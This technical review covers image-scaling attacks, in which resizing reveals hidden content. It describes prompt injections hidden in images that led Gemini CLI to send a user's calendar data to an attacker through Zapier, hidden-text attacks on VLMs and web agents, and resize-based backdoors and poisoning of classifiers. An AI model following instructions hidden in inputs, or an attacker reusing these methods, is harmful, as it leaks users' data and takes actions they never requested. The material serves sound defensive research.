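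The paper also reports a combined success rate, defined as the share of images for which both versions get the intended label. For ResNet-50 this is 71.4%, which can't be right under that definition, because only 68.5% of the large images got the intended label. The rate probably leaves out images whose large version failed. If so, about 49% of all images got the intended labels at both sizes.

Yu and colleagues say that their images deceive human observers too, but they support this with sample pictures and report no test with participants.

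### Hidden text at 512 and 64 pixels

Zhao and colleagues hid short instructions in images. Their generator draws a textured scene around the shape of the text, and they refined it on samples whose text a VLM could read only after the image was shrunk. They combined 30 texts with 10 kinds of scene to make 300 test images, and finalized the set before querying four hosted VLMs.

Each VLM received each image at 512×512 and again after Lanczos reduction to 64×64, with a prompt to describe the image and report any text. A separate language model, which did not see the image, compared each answer with the hidden text. An attack succeeded if the VLM reported the hidden text from the 64×64 copy but not from the 512×512 image. The researchers then repeated the test with copies larger than 64×64.

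| VLM | Success at 64×64 | Success at 128×128 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.33% | 15.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.67% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 62.67% | 17.7% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 54.33% | 7.0% |
| Average | 58.75% | 17.68% |

The average fell further to 6.85% at 224×224 and 5.60% at 336×336. The condition at 512 pixels stayed the same throughout, so the decline means the VLMs read the text less often in the larger copies. This fits the frequency argument, because a 224-pixel copy still has much of the texture that covers the letters.

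Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the images could influence web agents, models that operate a browser. Each test page had some harmless controls, ten elements that stood for actions an attacker might want, and one of the images. Gemini-3-Flash reported the hidden text in 67.67% of runs, against 37.33% with baseline images, and GPT-4o reported it in 30.33%, against 12.67%. Harmful actions remained rare. Gemini-3-Flash took them in 4.00% of runs, against 2.33% with baseline images, and GPT-4o in 3.67%, against 1.67%. If each agent made one run per image, that is 12 runs instead of 7 for Gemini-3-Flash and 11 instead of 5 for GPT-4o.

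The agent results provide little evidence about resizing because the page displayed each image at its full 512×512 pixels. The agents were also instructed to identify hidden text, which may account for much of what they found. An agent with an ordinary task would probably notice less.

### What people see at full size

A VLM may fail to report text that is plain to a person, and the 300-image test would still count that text as hidden.

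İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues (2026), in *Sorry Robot, Happy Human*, measured this gap with a font that draws one text in thin, sharp outlines and another in soft shading. At 512×512, ten participants transcribed the shaded text perfectly in 96.3% of cases. None of six hosted VLMs exceeded 1%, even when the prompt explained how to look for the shading. At 64×64, where the outlines disappeared, people read 98.7% of the shaded texts and the VLMs read between 93.7% and 100%. By Zhao and colleagues' criterion, nearly all of these images would count as successful attacks, although people could already read the "hidden" text at 512×512.

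Some senders already exploit the reverse case, in which people can read text that a model misses. Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When MLLMs miss what humans read*, collected 1,076 such images, mostly profile photos, from a working content-moderation system. The reviewing model had missed the web addresses, contact details and slogans in them. On a 100-point measure of transcription accuracy, human readers scored 98.6 and four off-the-shelf models scored between 8.3 and 24.4.

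Peng and colleagues also tested why shrinking helps. With the input held at 64 visual tokens, blurring away more of the fine detail raised a Qwen model's score from 29.2 to 67.0. Changing only the contrast helped much less. Removing fine detail therefore accounts for much of the improvement, though they could not rule out that having fewer tokens also helps.

It is hard to predict how often a VLM will read the revealed text. *SemVink* (Li, Cai and Wang, 2025) tested eleven VLMs on 112 images with hidden words or objects. Recognition rose from almost zero at full size to 91–100% after reduction. When Peng and colleagues tried newer models on the same benchmark, scores at one eighth of the original length were only 12.5 to 33.9. The two teams used different models and chose their small sizes differently, so the results are not directly comparable. On the moderation images, reduction to 40×40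 pixels raised one large Qwen model's score from 24.4 to 66.9 but lowered Claude Opus 5's from 22.3 to 11.1.

### Ordinary input sizes

The sweep is reassuring for images like those in the 300-image test, because most of the encoders described earlier work at 224 pixels or more, where fewer than 7% of the attacks succeeded. Hosted services also keep far more than 64 pixels of a large upload. *Know When to Zoom* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Sonnet needed text at least 4.2 pixels high on a 1024-pixel canvas and 12.0 pixels high on an 8000-pixel canvas. The smallest readable text was less than three times as tall on the larger canvas, whereas reducing 8000 pixels to 64 would shrink everything by a factor of 125. The risk is greater in systems that classify thumbnails or keep only tiny copies for a first check.

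The sweep does not show that 224 pixels is safe in general. Zhao and colleagues selected their training images for how legible they were at 64 pixels, and images designed for a larger copy might be more legible at 224. Letter size also matters. *SMSP* (2026) found that VLMs recognised hidden characters less often as the characters grew larger, while people still recognised nearly all of them. Larger letters can stay legible in a smaller copy because their structure is coarser, so smaller letters would need a larger copy.

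All the source images in the sweep were also 512 pixels wide. A 4096-pixel source reduced to 512 has the same β = 8 as the 64-pixel test, and it can contain texture too fine to survive in a 512-pixel copy. Yu and colleagues report success rates 6 to 25 percentage points higher for 768-pixel images than for 512-pixel ones, but the two sets of figures seem to come from different versions of their method, so the larger size may not explain the whole gain. A person is more likely to notice such a pattern in a very large image, because fitting the image on a screen also shrinks it.

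### Changing the kernel, then the size

Two comparisons can show which mechanism produced a suspicious pattern. Both start from the decoded source image and change one setting at a time.

In the first test, the investigator keeps the output at the size of the model view and changes only the kernel, making one copy with the pipeline's own resize and others with area, antialiased bilinear and antialiased Lanczos. If the pattern depends on the kernel, it should be clear in the pipeline's copy and missing or much weaker in the others. If it depends on the size, it should appear in all the antialiased copies.

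The comparison has to include antialiased kernels. Without antialiasing, bilinear, bicubic and Lanczos would all show the wolf, so someone who compared only those three could wrongly conclude that the kernel made no difference.

In the second test, the investigator keeps one antialiased kernel and changes the size, for example to 512, 256, 128 and 64 pixels. A size-dependent pattern becomes easier to read as the copy shrinks, until its strokes are too small to make out. A kernel-dependent pattern normally stays absent or faint at every size.

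| What the copies show | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Pattern in the pipeline's copy, but not in antialiased copies of the same size | Kernel-dependent |
| Pattern in all antialiased copies of that size, but unreadable in larger ones | Size-dependent |
| Pattern readable in the largest copies and harder to read as they shrink | Ordinary or faint text in the source |

Two harmless rows of pixels can be used to check the procedure. At β = 3, the result for the white strip with every third column black depends on the kernel, but area scaling gives the same light grey at β = 3, 6 and 12, so changing the size produces no new pattern. For the 24-pixel row, area scaling at β = 2 gives 160, 160, 160, 160, 100, 100, 100, 100, 100, 220, 220, 100, and the stroke merges with the texture on its right. At β = 4 the stroke is separate from the texture, both with area scaling and with antialiased bilinear.

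ScaleGuard, Zhao and colleagues' proposed detector, automates a similar comparison across sizes and kernels. In a manual check, a person should look at every copy and also run the VLM on it. With the outlined and shaded font, someone relying only on the VLMs' answers would conclude that the shaded text first appeared in the small copy, but people could already read it at 512 pixels.

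## What has been shown on deployed systems

Researchers have used crafted images against commercial systems since 2019. The most thorough results are for image classifiers that are now several years old. The best evidence on VLMs is a set of demonstrations without success rates.

### Cloud image services in 2019

Xiao and colleagues tested the image-recognition services of Microsoft Azure, Baidu, Alibaba's Aliyun and Tencent. Customers upload a picture and get back labels with confidence scores, but they don't see the resized copy. The researchers didn't know its size or which kernel produced it.

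The researchers could guess each service's input size and resize kernel because most classifiers of the time took square images between 201 and 300 pixels wide, and the common frameworks resized with nearest, bilinear or bicubic kernels. With two likely libraries, that made 600 combinations, and trying them all took 150 queries and a few minutes at most. The researchers then sent each service a picture that would look like a wolf after resizing. The one sent to Baidu showed a sheep at full size.

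| Service | Inferred input size | Inferred kernel | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure | 227×227 | OpenCV bilinear | Wolf, 0.98 |
| Baidu | 256×256 | OpenCV bicubic | Grey wolf, 0.94 |
| Aliyun | 224×224 | OpenCV bilinear | Grey wolf, 49%; white wolf, 30% |
| Tencent | 224×224 | OpenCV bilinear | Grey wolf, 88% |

A larger test used 935 photographs from 17 categories, none of them sheep or similar animals. The researchers cropped each photograph to 800×600 pixels and altered it so that the resized copy would show a sheep. Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent gave "sheep" or "goat" as the top label for every image. Azure tagged more than 60% of them as sheep with a confidence above 0.9.

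These results are good evidence of what the services received, but weaker evidence of what a person would have overlooked. Reducing 800×600 pixels to 224×224 gives a scaling ratio β of only about 3.6 across and 2.7 down. Plain bilinear scaling reads about 42% of the source pixels in this case, so the changes have to be dense. In the later experiment by Quiring, Klein and colleagues, participants missed the hidden picture in most images only when the ratio exceeded 5, so many of the 935 pictures may have looked odd at full size. An attacker could have avoided this by uploading larger images.

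Documents such as claim forms are mostly white, which makes them harder to alter unnoticed than photographs. Xiao and colleagues describe a white source with a black target as the worst case for an attacker, because the changed pixels show up as dark dots. Cropping or blurring an image before the resize can also spoil the pattern, unless the attacker knows about these steps and allows for them.

The researchers reported the problem to all four companies. Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent confirmed it and were working on fixes when the paper appeared, while Microsoft acknowledged it and was discussing possible solutions. The results don't establish whether today's versions of these services are vulnerable.

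Xiao and colleagues also tested web browsers, where a person rather than a model sees the resized image. They put the 672×224 sheep on a web page that displayed it at 224×224, and opened the page in Firefox, Edge, Internet Explorer, Chrome and Safari. They concluded that browsers could be vulnerable too. They worried, among other things, that an advertisement for illegal drugs could look harmless to a content moderator at full size but show the drugs on a particular phone. The browser versions, such as Chrome 63 and Firefox 59, date from 2018 or earlier, so the test is a poor guide to current browsers.

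### Training images that change after resizing

A company that checks its training data usually looks at the full-size images, but the model learns from the resized ones. In *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks*, Quiring and Rieck (2020) tested in a laboratory whether someone could use this difference to plant bad examples. They used a small classifier with 32×32-pixel inputs and ten object classes. The source images were 256×256 pixels, a scaling ratio β of 8, and TensorFlow 1.13 reduced them with its default bilinear kernel.

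Their first attack was a backdoor, which makes a model output a chosen class whenever a certain mark appears. The researchers added a black square to the lower-left corner of some training images and relabeled those images as the chosen class. With 5% of the training data altered, the backdoor worked almost every time, and accuracy on ordinary images hardly changed. The backdoor worked just as well when the square appeared only after resizing. At full size, the corner had some unusual noise, which the researchers thought a quick check would probably miss.

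The second attack left every label correct. To make the model classify a particular picture of a dog as a cat, for example, an attacker blends a copy of that picture into many training pictures of cats at 30% opacity. The faint dog is ordinarily visible on close inspection. When Quiring and Rieck hid it so that it appeared only after resizing, they could not see it in the full-size images even on close inspection, and the attack succeeded nearly as often as when the dog was visible. They tested 50 pairs of classes, and the attack succeeded more often when more images were altered.

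Either attack requires the attacker to know the model's input size and resize kernel and to be able to alter the training data. An employee or an outside contractor might meet both conditions. Someone who adds images to a public dataset would find it harder, because developers may resize the images in different ways.

Quiring and Rieck point out that an attacker could use the resize to hide a mark in training images and later put the same mark on a real road sign. The model would respond to the sign even in an unaltered photo. Changing the kernel after training would not undo what the model had learned, so a company that discovered the attack would also have to find the altered images and retrain.

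### Hidden instructions in Gemini and other products

The 2019 attacks changed the labels that models assigned to images. In August 2025, Trail of Bits used the same weakness in image resizing to give instructions to vision-language models (VLMs), some of which could act on a user's behalf. Newer models are less likely to need a fixed input size, but the software around them may still shrink large uploads.

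The company reports successful attacks on six systems:

| System | What it is |
|---|---|
| Gemini CLI | Google's command-line tool for working with Gemini |
| Vertex AI Studio | Google's website for building with its models |
| Gemini's web interface | The ordinary chat page |
| Gemini's API | The programming interface, reached here through a separate command-line program |
| Google Assistant | The voice assistant, on an Android phone |
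| Genspark | Another company's AI agent |

In each case, the uploaded picture looked harmless at full size, but the model received a smaller copy containing readable instructions. Trail of Bits first had to use test images to work out how each system resized uploads. An outsider could do this, as with the cloud services.

The post shows the most serious consequence in the Gemini CLI. The user had connected the tool to Zapier, a service that links applications such as calendars and email. The user then uploaded a harmless-looking picture and saw no preview of the reduced copy. Gemini followed the instructions in that copy and used Zapier to send data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker's email address. The tool did not ask for permission because its settings file marked the Zapier connection as trusted, which approved every action in advance.

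The attack depended on more than the resize. The user had to upload the attacker's picture, and Gemini had to treat text inside it as a request. Zapier gave the model access to the calendar and a way to send the data out. A confirmation prompt would have let the user refuse an email they had never requested, and they could have read the instructions in a preview of the resized image before the model acted on them.

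Correcting the resize would have stopped the attack in this picture, but not the same instructions in ordinary text, in faint text or on a web page the model was reading. Trail of Bits recommends requiring confirmation for sensitive actions as part of the strongest defence.

The harm a hidden instruction can do depends mostly on what the model is allowed to do. If a claims system only transcribes forms, the instruction could corrupt the transcription, which is harmful if nobody checks it. If the same model can also approve payments or send customer records, the instruction could trigger those actions.

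The demonstrations show that the attack worked on real products, but not how reliably. Trail of Bits does not report the number of attempts or the success rates. It claims to have stolen data on "systems including" the Gemini CLI, but describes only the CLI case in detail. It also says the problem extends far beyond the systems it lists, but does not name the others. Press coverage such as SecurityWeek's *AI Systems Vulnerable to Prompt Injection via Image Scaling Attack* repeats the company's findings and adds no independent test.

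### Google's response

Google acknowledged the findings but did not consider them a vulnerability in its default configuration, according to AllMind AI's *Honey, I shrunk the image and now I'm pwned*, a summary for investors. Google reportedly argued that users must override the default safety settings for the attack to succeed. This secondhand account may not reflect everything Google said.

Trail of Bits, however, says that it used a default configuration. Both statements can be true, because Trail of Bits means the default configuration for the Zapier connection, which switched off confirmation in the Gemini CLI. A user who followed the standard Zapier setup might not have realised that it removed a safeguard.

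Google's argument also applies only to the unauthorised action. In Vertex AI Studio, the displayed image differed from the one the model received, whether or not anyone had approved Zapier in advance. A hidden instruction could still have changed Gemini's answer there, even if it could not have sent out anyone's calendar data.

Google has since described broader protections for Gemini when it acts as an agent. According to *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works*, classifiers scan web pages, emails and files for hidden instructions before the agent plans its work. Fixed rules limit which links and outside addresses the agent can send information to, and a separate agent is supposed to require explicit confirmation before high-impact actions. This step would probably have interrupted the calendar leak if the system counted emailing calendar data as high-impact.

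None of these measures changes how Gemini resizes an image. If the classifiers scan the full-size file, they might miss text that appears only in the reduced copy. An operator who adds a similar scanner should therefore run it on both the upload and the reduced copy that the model receives.

Google does not appear to have announced a fix to the resize itself, and nobody appears to have published a retest of the six systems. Trail of Bits' results describe those products as they were in August 2025, and any of them may have changed since.

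### The 84.5% figure for Gemini 2.5 Flash

*Chameleon* (Zeeshan and Satti, 2025) appears to give a success rate for Gemini. Its program alters a large image, has Gemini 2.5 Flash analyse the reduced version and uses the answer to adjust the alteration, repeating this up to 50 times. The abstract gives a success rate of 84.5%, compared with 32.1% for static images, which are not adjusted in response to the model's answers.

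Neither number appears in the paper's results, which report 87 successes in 100 trials for one search method and 91 in 100 for another, and include no static images. The paper therefore has no data to support the claim that the adaptive method is far better. It also has none for the abstract's claim that the attack reduced decision accuracy by over 45% in multi-step tasks.

Zeeshan and Satti tested 20 images on one model with five prompts, so the 100 trials may be every image paired with every prompt. If so, the trials were not independent, and a few unusually easy images could have raised the success rate considerably.

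The paper also leaves unclear what counted as a success. It defines success as the model carrying out the injected prompt or fulfilling some other adversarial goal, but does not specify a goal for each image. It separately reports how often Gemini gave "unintended" classifications or responses, and those rates are also exactly 87% and 91%, so a success may have been just an unexpected answer. VLMs sometimes give different answers to the same image, and the paper reports no control with unaltered images to show how often this happened.

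The paper also does not establish that resizing caused the changed answers, because it does not report a comparison with the altered images at full size. Success was between 86% and 92% with nearest, bilinear and bicubic resizing, which Zeeshan and Satti interpret as near-complete transferability between kernels. But an image made for one kernel should often fail with another. If the same images did work with all three, the noise in them may have changed Gemini's answers even without resizing.

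The alterations were not especially small, although the paper calls them imperceptible. For the first search method, the average distance from the original corresponds to a typical change of about 22 levels out of 255, or a PSNR of roughly 21 decibels. This is below the 25 decibels that Quiring, Klein and colleagues regarded as a strong match. The largest change corresponds to about 13 decibels, which they would have counted as a failure. Zeeshan and Satti do not report testing whether people noticed the alterations.

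Some of the paper's other figures are also inconsistent. The first method needed an average of 23.4 rounds to succeed, and each round involves a query to Gemini, yet the paper reports only 12.47 queries per trial. At the stated 26 seconds per query, even 12.47 queries would take more than five minutes, but the reported average time is about two. Given all these problems, the 84.5% figure provides almost no evidence of how vulnerable Gemini is.

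### Tests in 2026

The 300-image test by Zhao and colleagues is much more careful. It also included images from two existing generators, which succeeded 41% and 13% of the time on average, compared with 59% for the team's own method.

Zhao and colleagues shrank the images to 64×64 themselves, so their experiment does not show that any provider would shrink a 512-pixel upload that far. They acknowledge this and describe the reduction as a controlled stress test.

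The success rate also depends heavily on how much of the hidden text a model has to recover. In a separate test of defences, the researchers gave 70 crafted images to a smaller Qwen model. A judge that accepted partial matches counted 61.4% of the images as successes, while one that required an exact match counted 15.7%. Partial recovery might be enough for a one-word command, but an email address with two wrong letters would be useless to an attacker.

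*Researchers hid a prompt injection inside a PNG* (Sood, July 2026) reported that a harmless-looking image could make AI coding assistants expose sensitive data. An attack that uses an image file doesn't necessarily depend on resizing, because the image can carry instructions as faint text or in the file's metadata, among other places. To attribute such a case to resizing, an investigator would have to show that the instruction was absent from the source image and present in the image the model received.

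There appears to be no published test from 2026 in which a provider's own resize revealed a hidden instruction to one of its current models. An operator who needs to know whether a service is vulnerable today has to test it.

### Use outside research

None of these studies documents an attack on a real victim. In 2019, Xiao and colleagues wrote that they had no evidence of anyone using the technique to poison training data. Trail of Bits describes only its own demonstrations, and SecurityWeek's report mentions no use by criminals.

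In the closest known case, Peng, Huang and colleagues found images with messages that people could read but the model in a working moderation system missed. This is the reverse of an image with instructions that only a model receives.

One possible reason for the lack of known attacks is that simpler methods work. An attacker who can send someone a document can put instructions in small or pale text without learning how the recipient's software resizes images. The extra effort makes most sense when a person is likely to inspect the file at full size before a model reads it.

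Successful attacks could also have gone unnoticed, because the uploaded file looks harmless and the resulting answer or action may look like an ordinary model error. An operator can check past uploads only if it has kept the source images and knows which resize settings the system used at the time.

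## Why the same named resize differs between libraries

A log entry of "bilinear, 224×224" does not fully specify the resize, because libraries implement bilinear resizing differently. In the 2019 wolf example, OpenCV's bilinear method copied every third line of pixels, and those lines held the wolf. Pillow's bilinear method stretches the kernel, so at β = 3 it would give the wolf's pixels a third of the weight and the sheep's pixels two thirds. The model would then receive an image of a sheep with a pale wolf over it.

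Libraries differ in whether they widen the kernel when shrinking an image, where they place the sampling positions, which bicubic formula they use, and how they round the result.

### Defaults in five resize functions

The table below compares five common functions. The Pillow entries come from an unversioned copy of *Resample.c*, the source file that computes the resize. OpenCV's *Geometric Image Transformations* documents version 5.0, and PyTorch's *torch.nn.functional.interpolate* documents PyTorch 2.12. PyTorch's *Resize* documents torchvision, PyTorch's companion library for images, whose current default dates from version 0.17. The TensorFlow defaults come from the TensorFlow 2.0 documentation. "Half-pixel" means the formula g(p) = (p + 0.5)β − 0.5, and a is the free parameter in the bicubic kernel.

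| | Pillow | OpenCV `resize` | PyTorch `interpolate` | torchvision `Resize` | TensorFlow `tf.image.resize` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default kernel | None in this file; the caller passes one | Bilinear | Nearest | Bilinear | Bilinear |
| Antialiasing by default | Always, for bilinear, bicubic and Lanczos | No | No | Yes, for bilinear and bicubic | No |
| Pixel centres | Half-pixel | Half-pixel, except nearest | Half-pixel, except nearest | As Pillow or PyTorch, depending on the input | Half-pixel |
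| Bicubic a | −0.5 | −0.75 | −0.75 plain, −0.5 antialiased | −0.5 by default | −0.5 |
| Rounding and clipping | After each pass, for 8-bit images | Not documented | Clips 8-bit tensors, not float tensors | As Pillow or PyTorch | Bicubic returns floats |
| Arithmetic | Integer for 8-bit images, otherwise floating-point | Not documented | Floating-point, with a separate 8-bit route on the CPU | As Pillow or PyTorch | Floating-point output |

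OpenCV's page doesn't include the half-pixel formula or the value of a. The formula comes from Quiring and colleagues, and the value, −0.75, comes from a comment in PyTorch's source code, reproduced in Supermodel's *use_keys_cubic Class*, that lists it as the setting for compatibility with OpenCV. OpenCV also has a separate "bit exact" bilinear mode, so the ordinary mode may not return exactly the same values on every machine.

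### The antialiasing flag

For years, torchvision's `Resize` treated the same picture differently depending on whether the program passed it in as a Pillow image or a tensor. Pillow resized Pillow images with antialiasing, while PyTorch resized tensors without it by default.

PyTorch's early documentation gives the antialiasing default for tensors as False and allows antialiasing only for bilinear resizing. Later releases changed the default to None, which turned antialiasing off for tensors and on for Pillow images. Version 0.17 changed it to True to make the two consistent. Code that resizes tensors using the default therefore produces different model input after an upgrade from an earlier version to 0.17 or later.

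Setting `antialias=False` has no effect on Pillow images, because Pillow always applies antialiasing in its bilinear and bicubic modes. A developer who tries the setting on a Pillow image could conclude that it makes no difference, then deploy it on tensors, where it turns off antialiasing.

The flag can affect accuracy on ordinary images. In a GitHub discussion from before the change, NicolasHug of the torchvision project compared pretrained classifiers on Pillow images, tensors resized without antialiasing and tensors resized with it. In these partial results, all the models except EfficientNet, an outlier, were significantly less accurate on tensors unless antialiasing was on. Another contributor pointed out that the project had trained its models on images resized by Pillow. The loss may therefore come partly from the mismatch with training, not just from aliasing, and a model trained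 on images resized without antialiasing could lose accuracy when it is turned on.

TensorFlow's antialiasing flag has the same purpose but is still off by default in version 2.0. The Keras version of the function, `tf.keras.ops.image.resize`, has the same defaults, bilinear without antialiasing. PyTorch's lower-level `interpolate` also leaves antialiasing off. If a developer turns it on in `interpolate` and keeps the half-pixel positions, the result should match Pillow's when the image shrinks.

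The flags matter much less when an image is enlarged, because the kernel is not stretched. In an example from TensorFlow's *tf.image.resize*, a small picture was enlarged with the default bilinear kernel, and the maximum difference between the results with and without antialiasing was 0. PyTorch's flag can still change an enlarged bicubic image, because it also selects a different value of a. A test suite that uses only small images, which are enlarged, could easily miss a wrong setting.

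### Where the sampling positions fall

An example on the same TensorFlow page shows which pixel-centre convention the resize function uses. It takes a 5×5 image with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and reduces it to three rows. The first output row begins 0.667, 0.333. This matches the half-pixel formula, which puts the first sampling position at 0.5 × 5/3 − 0.5 = 1/3, so source row 0 gets two thirds of the weight and row 1 gets one third. If the function used g(p) = pβ, the first position would be 0 and the output row would begin 1, 0.

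TensorFlow's lower-level `tf.raw_ops.ResizeBicubic` defaults to `half_pixel_centers=False`, so a program that calls it directly may sample at different positions than one that calls `tf.image.resize`.

PyTorch's `align_corners` setting moves the positions in another way. When it is on, the first and last sampling positions fall exactly on the first and last source pixels:

g(p) = p(n − 1)/(n′ − 1)

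With `align_corners` on, the sampling positions for a reduction from 896 pixels to 224 run from 0 to 895 instead of from 1.5 to 893.5, and the distance between them increases from 4 pixels to about 4.01. The positions hardly change in the middle of the picture, so a developer who compares only the centre could overlook the difference. Every position falls halfway between two pixels when the setting is off, but the positions drift relative to the pixel grid when it is on, so plain bilinear copies single pixels in some parts of the picture and averages pairs in others. The setting is off by default and applies only to the linear, bilinear, bicubic and trilinear modes.

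PyTorch also has two nearest-neighbour modes. At β = 3, `nearest` copies pixels 0, 3, 6 and so on, while `nearest-exact` copies 1, 4, 7 and so on. If every third column of a white strip is black, as in the earlier example, one mode can return an all-black image and the other an all-white one.

PyTorch describes `nearest` as matching a "buggy" OpenCV method. According to PyTorch's *Added nearest-exact interpolation mode (#64501)*, the developers kept it because correcting it would have had a large impact on already trained models. The newer `nearest-exact` mode matches the image libraries Pillow and scikit-image. OpenCV also added an `INTER_NEAREST_EXACT` mode and kept the old one. In both PyTorch and OpenCV, the shorter name still selects the older sampling positions.

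### Area, bicubic and Lanczos

OpenCV recommends its area mode, `INTER_AREA`, for shrinking images, but the default is bilinear, so a developer who wants every source pixel to contribute to the result has to select area mode explicitly. Area scaling is a large improvement on plain bilinear, but it still left a faint stripe in the earlier striped picture and extra circles in the test by Parmar and colleagues. The documentation therefore overstates the benefit when it calls the results moiré-free, meaning free of false stripes.

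The recommendation applies only to shrinking. When enlarging an image, `INTER_AREA` behaves much like nearest-neighbour, so a pipeline that uses it for every upload will make small images blocky. The 2.15 documentation for TensorFlow describes TensorFlow's area method as the same as OpenCV's.

In PyTorch, turning on antialiasing for bicubic widens the kernel and changes a from −0.75, which matches OpenCV, to −0.5, which matches Pillow. On the earlier twelve-pixel row, the formulas give a middle output of about 81 without antialiasing and 153 with it. Changing only a would give 87.5, so nearly all of the difference comes from the width. TensorFlow uses −0.5, so even without antialiasing its bicubic differs slightly from PyTorch's.

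"Lanczos" is just as ambiguous. Pillow's version extends three pixels on either side of the sampling position before stretching. OpenCV's uses a fixed neighbourhood of 8×8 pixels, or four on either side, and TensorFlow offers versions with a radius of three or five. PyTorch 2.12 has a version with a radius of three that runs only on the CPU and only with antialiasing, while torchvision's `Resize` does not support Lanczos for tensors.

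### Rounding and clipping

Even when the kernel, width and positions agree, differences in arithmetic can slightly change the output. For 8-bit images, Pillow converts the weights to fixed-point integers with 22 fractional bits. It resizes the image horizontally, rounds each value to a whole number and clips it to 0–255, then does the same vertically. A floating-point resize keeps fractions and out-of-range values between the two passes.

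Rounding between the horizontal and vertical passes usually shifts a result by one level at most. Clipping can shift it further, because bicubic and Lanczos overshoot at sharp edges. At the corner of a white area on black, for example, an antialiased bicubic kernel can produce about 266 just inside the vertical edge in the horizontal pass. Pillow clips this to 255. If the vertical pass then gives half its weight to black rows, Pillow's result is about 128, while the floating-point result is about 133. Printed text has many such corners, so Pillow and floating-point resizing should differ more on a scanned form than on a soft photograph.

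In PyTorch, bicubic and Lanczos resizing can produce negative values or values above 255 for some number types. PyTorch clips these values automatically for 8-bit tensors but otherwise leaves clipping to the caller. *Add uint8 support for CPU images in interpolate(mode='bicubic') (#103252)* describes PyTorch's 8-bit bicubic code for the CPU, which was written to match Pillow as closely as possible when antialiasing is on. Converting an image to floating-point before resizing rather than after can therefore change the result slightly.

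An image's storage format can also affect how it is resized. Pillow's main resampling routine does not accept images with one bit per pixel, a common format for black-and-white scans, or images that store colours as entries in a palette. The calling code has to convert these images to greyscale or full colour first, or use another method such as nearest-neighbour. Two scans of the same form could therefore be resized differently because one scanner saved greyscale and the other saved pure black and white.

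### Settings outside the kernel

Pillow can also save time by shrinking an image in two steps if a program sets the `reducing_gap` argument. It first reduces the image by a whole-number factor with the fast `reduce()` method, then uses the requested kernel for the rest. The argument controls how much reduction is left for the kernel. At β = 16, a gap of 2.0 lets `reduce()` shrink the image by a factor of 8 and leaves a factor of 2 for the kernel.

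The `resize()` function takes this shortcut only when the program sets the argument. Pillow's `thumbnail()` function uses a gap of 2.0 by default, which the Pillow release notes describe as very close to a full resize. For JPEG files, `thumbnail()` also calls `draft()`, which configures the decoder to produce a smaller picture, so the full-size pixels never exist in memory. A program that replaces `resize()` with `thumbnail()` may therefore get slightly different pixels with the same kernel. A JPEG and a PNG that decode to the same full-size picture may also give different thumbnails.

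An environment variable can also change which library does the resizing. Since September 2025, Albumentations (2025), a library for preparing training images, has let users choose OpenCV (the default), Pillow or pyvips by setting `ALBUMENTATIONS_RESIZE`. Two servers with the same code and package versions could therefore resize images differently if the variable is set on only one of them.

### How much the library changed measured results

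Parmar and colleagues measured these effects on the scores that researchers use to rank image generators. The main score is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares two sets of images. The Inception classifier turns each image into a list of features, and the score compares the mean μ and covariance Σ of the features in the first set with μ̂ and Σ̂ in the second:

FID = ‖μ − μ̂‖² + Tr(Σ + Σ̂ − 2(ΣΣ̂)^½)

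Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Identical sets score 0, and lower means more alike.

Inception takes 299×299-pixel images, so 1024×1024 photographs of faces have to shrink by a factor of about 3.4. The researchers compared a set of real faces with itself, resizing one copy with Pillow's bicubic kernel and the other with a different method. Any score above 0 therefore had to come from the difference in resizing. They then replaced the second copy with faces from StyleGAN2, an image generator. The last column below shows those results.

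| Resize used for the second set | FID, same real faces | PSNR, same real faces | FID, generated faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pillow bicubic | 0 | Identical | 2.98 |
| Pillow bilinear | 0.64 | 45.7 dB | 4.03 |
| TensorFlow bilinear | 4.34 | 37.66 dB | 7.45 |
| PyTorch bilinear | 4.36 | 37.66 dB | 7.45 |
| Nearest | 7.43 | 35.16 dB | 10.67 |

Recent generators typically differed by less than 1 FID on this dataset. Switching from bicubic to bilinear within Pillow changed the score by 0.64, but switching to another library's bilinear changed it by more than 4. The choice of resize could therefore affect the score more than the choice of generator. TensorFlow and PyTorch nearly agreed because both used a plain bilinear kernel without antialiasing, which explains most of their gap with Pillow.

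A PSNR of 37.66 decibels corresponds to a typical difference of about three brightness levels out of 255. Most people would not notice that difference in a face, and the two images would count as a strong match under the threshold Quiring and colleagues used, but the classifier's features still changed substantially.

Using the same resize for both sets removed most of the disagreement but not all of it. StyleGAN2 scored 2.98 with Pillow bicubic, 2.75 with PyTorch bilinear and 2.68 with nearest. On MetFaces, a second set of faces, the scores fell from 65.32 to 57.46 and 55.09. Lower scores are better, so a worse resize improved the score in both cases. Parmar and colleagues interpret this as a loss of sensitivity, since antialiased copies preserve more of the differences between real and generated images.

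The resize also affected training. The team reduced the faces from 1024 to 256 pixels with four methods and trained StyleGAN2 three times on each version. Average scores were 4.82 for nearest, 5.08 for plain TensorFlow, 5.13 for plain PyTorch, and 6.21 for Pillow bicubic. In other tests, changing the resize used in evaluation could change which model or saved checkpoint scored best.

Saving an intermediate copy as a JPEG could matter even more. Face images of 256×256 pixels saved at Pillow's default JPEG quality of 75 differed from lossless copies by about 21 FID, although they looked alike. Rounding the pixels to 8 bits changed FID by less than 0.01.

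These measurements used Pillow 8.0.1, TensorFlow 2.0 and the `interpolate` function in PyTorch 1.9. At the time, torchvision's `Resize` was a wrapper around Pillow and would have antialiased the images, so "PyTorch bilinear" could mean either of two operations. FID summarises whole sets of images and does not measure whether a model would misread a digit on a form. The torchvision comparison is closer to that question because it measured classification accuracy, and its results are consistent with these.

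### Hugging Face's slow and fast image processors

Hugging Face's Transformers library has moved many models from its older "slow" image processors, which resize with Pillow, to "fast" ones, which use torchvision. Users who loaded a model with a slow processor began to see a warning about the change. A user running Google's Gemma 3 quoted it in the forum thread *What means “using a slow image processor?*. According to the warning, the fast processor would become the default in version 4.52, even for models saved with a slow one, causing "minor differences in outputs". Setting `use_fast=False` would keep the slow processor.

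The fast processors use torchvision, according to the Hugging Face documentation for version 5.3.0. A reply in that thread wrongly calls them "Rust-backed", which could send someone to the wrong code. By version 5.10.1, Hugging Face's *Image Processor* describes interchangeable backends, with torchvision as the default. Individual models may still differ, so a developer should check which class the program loads.

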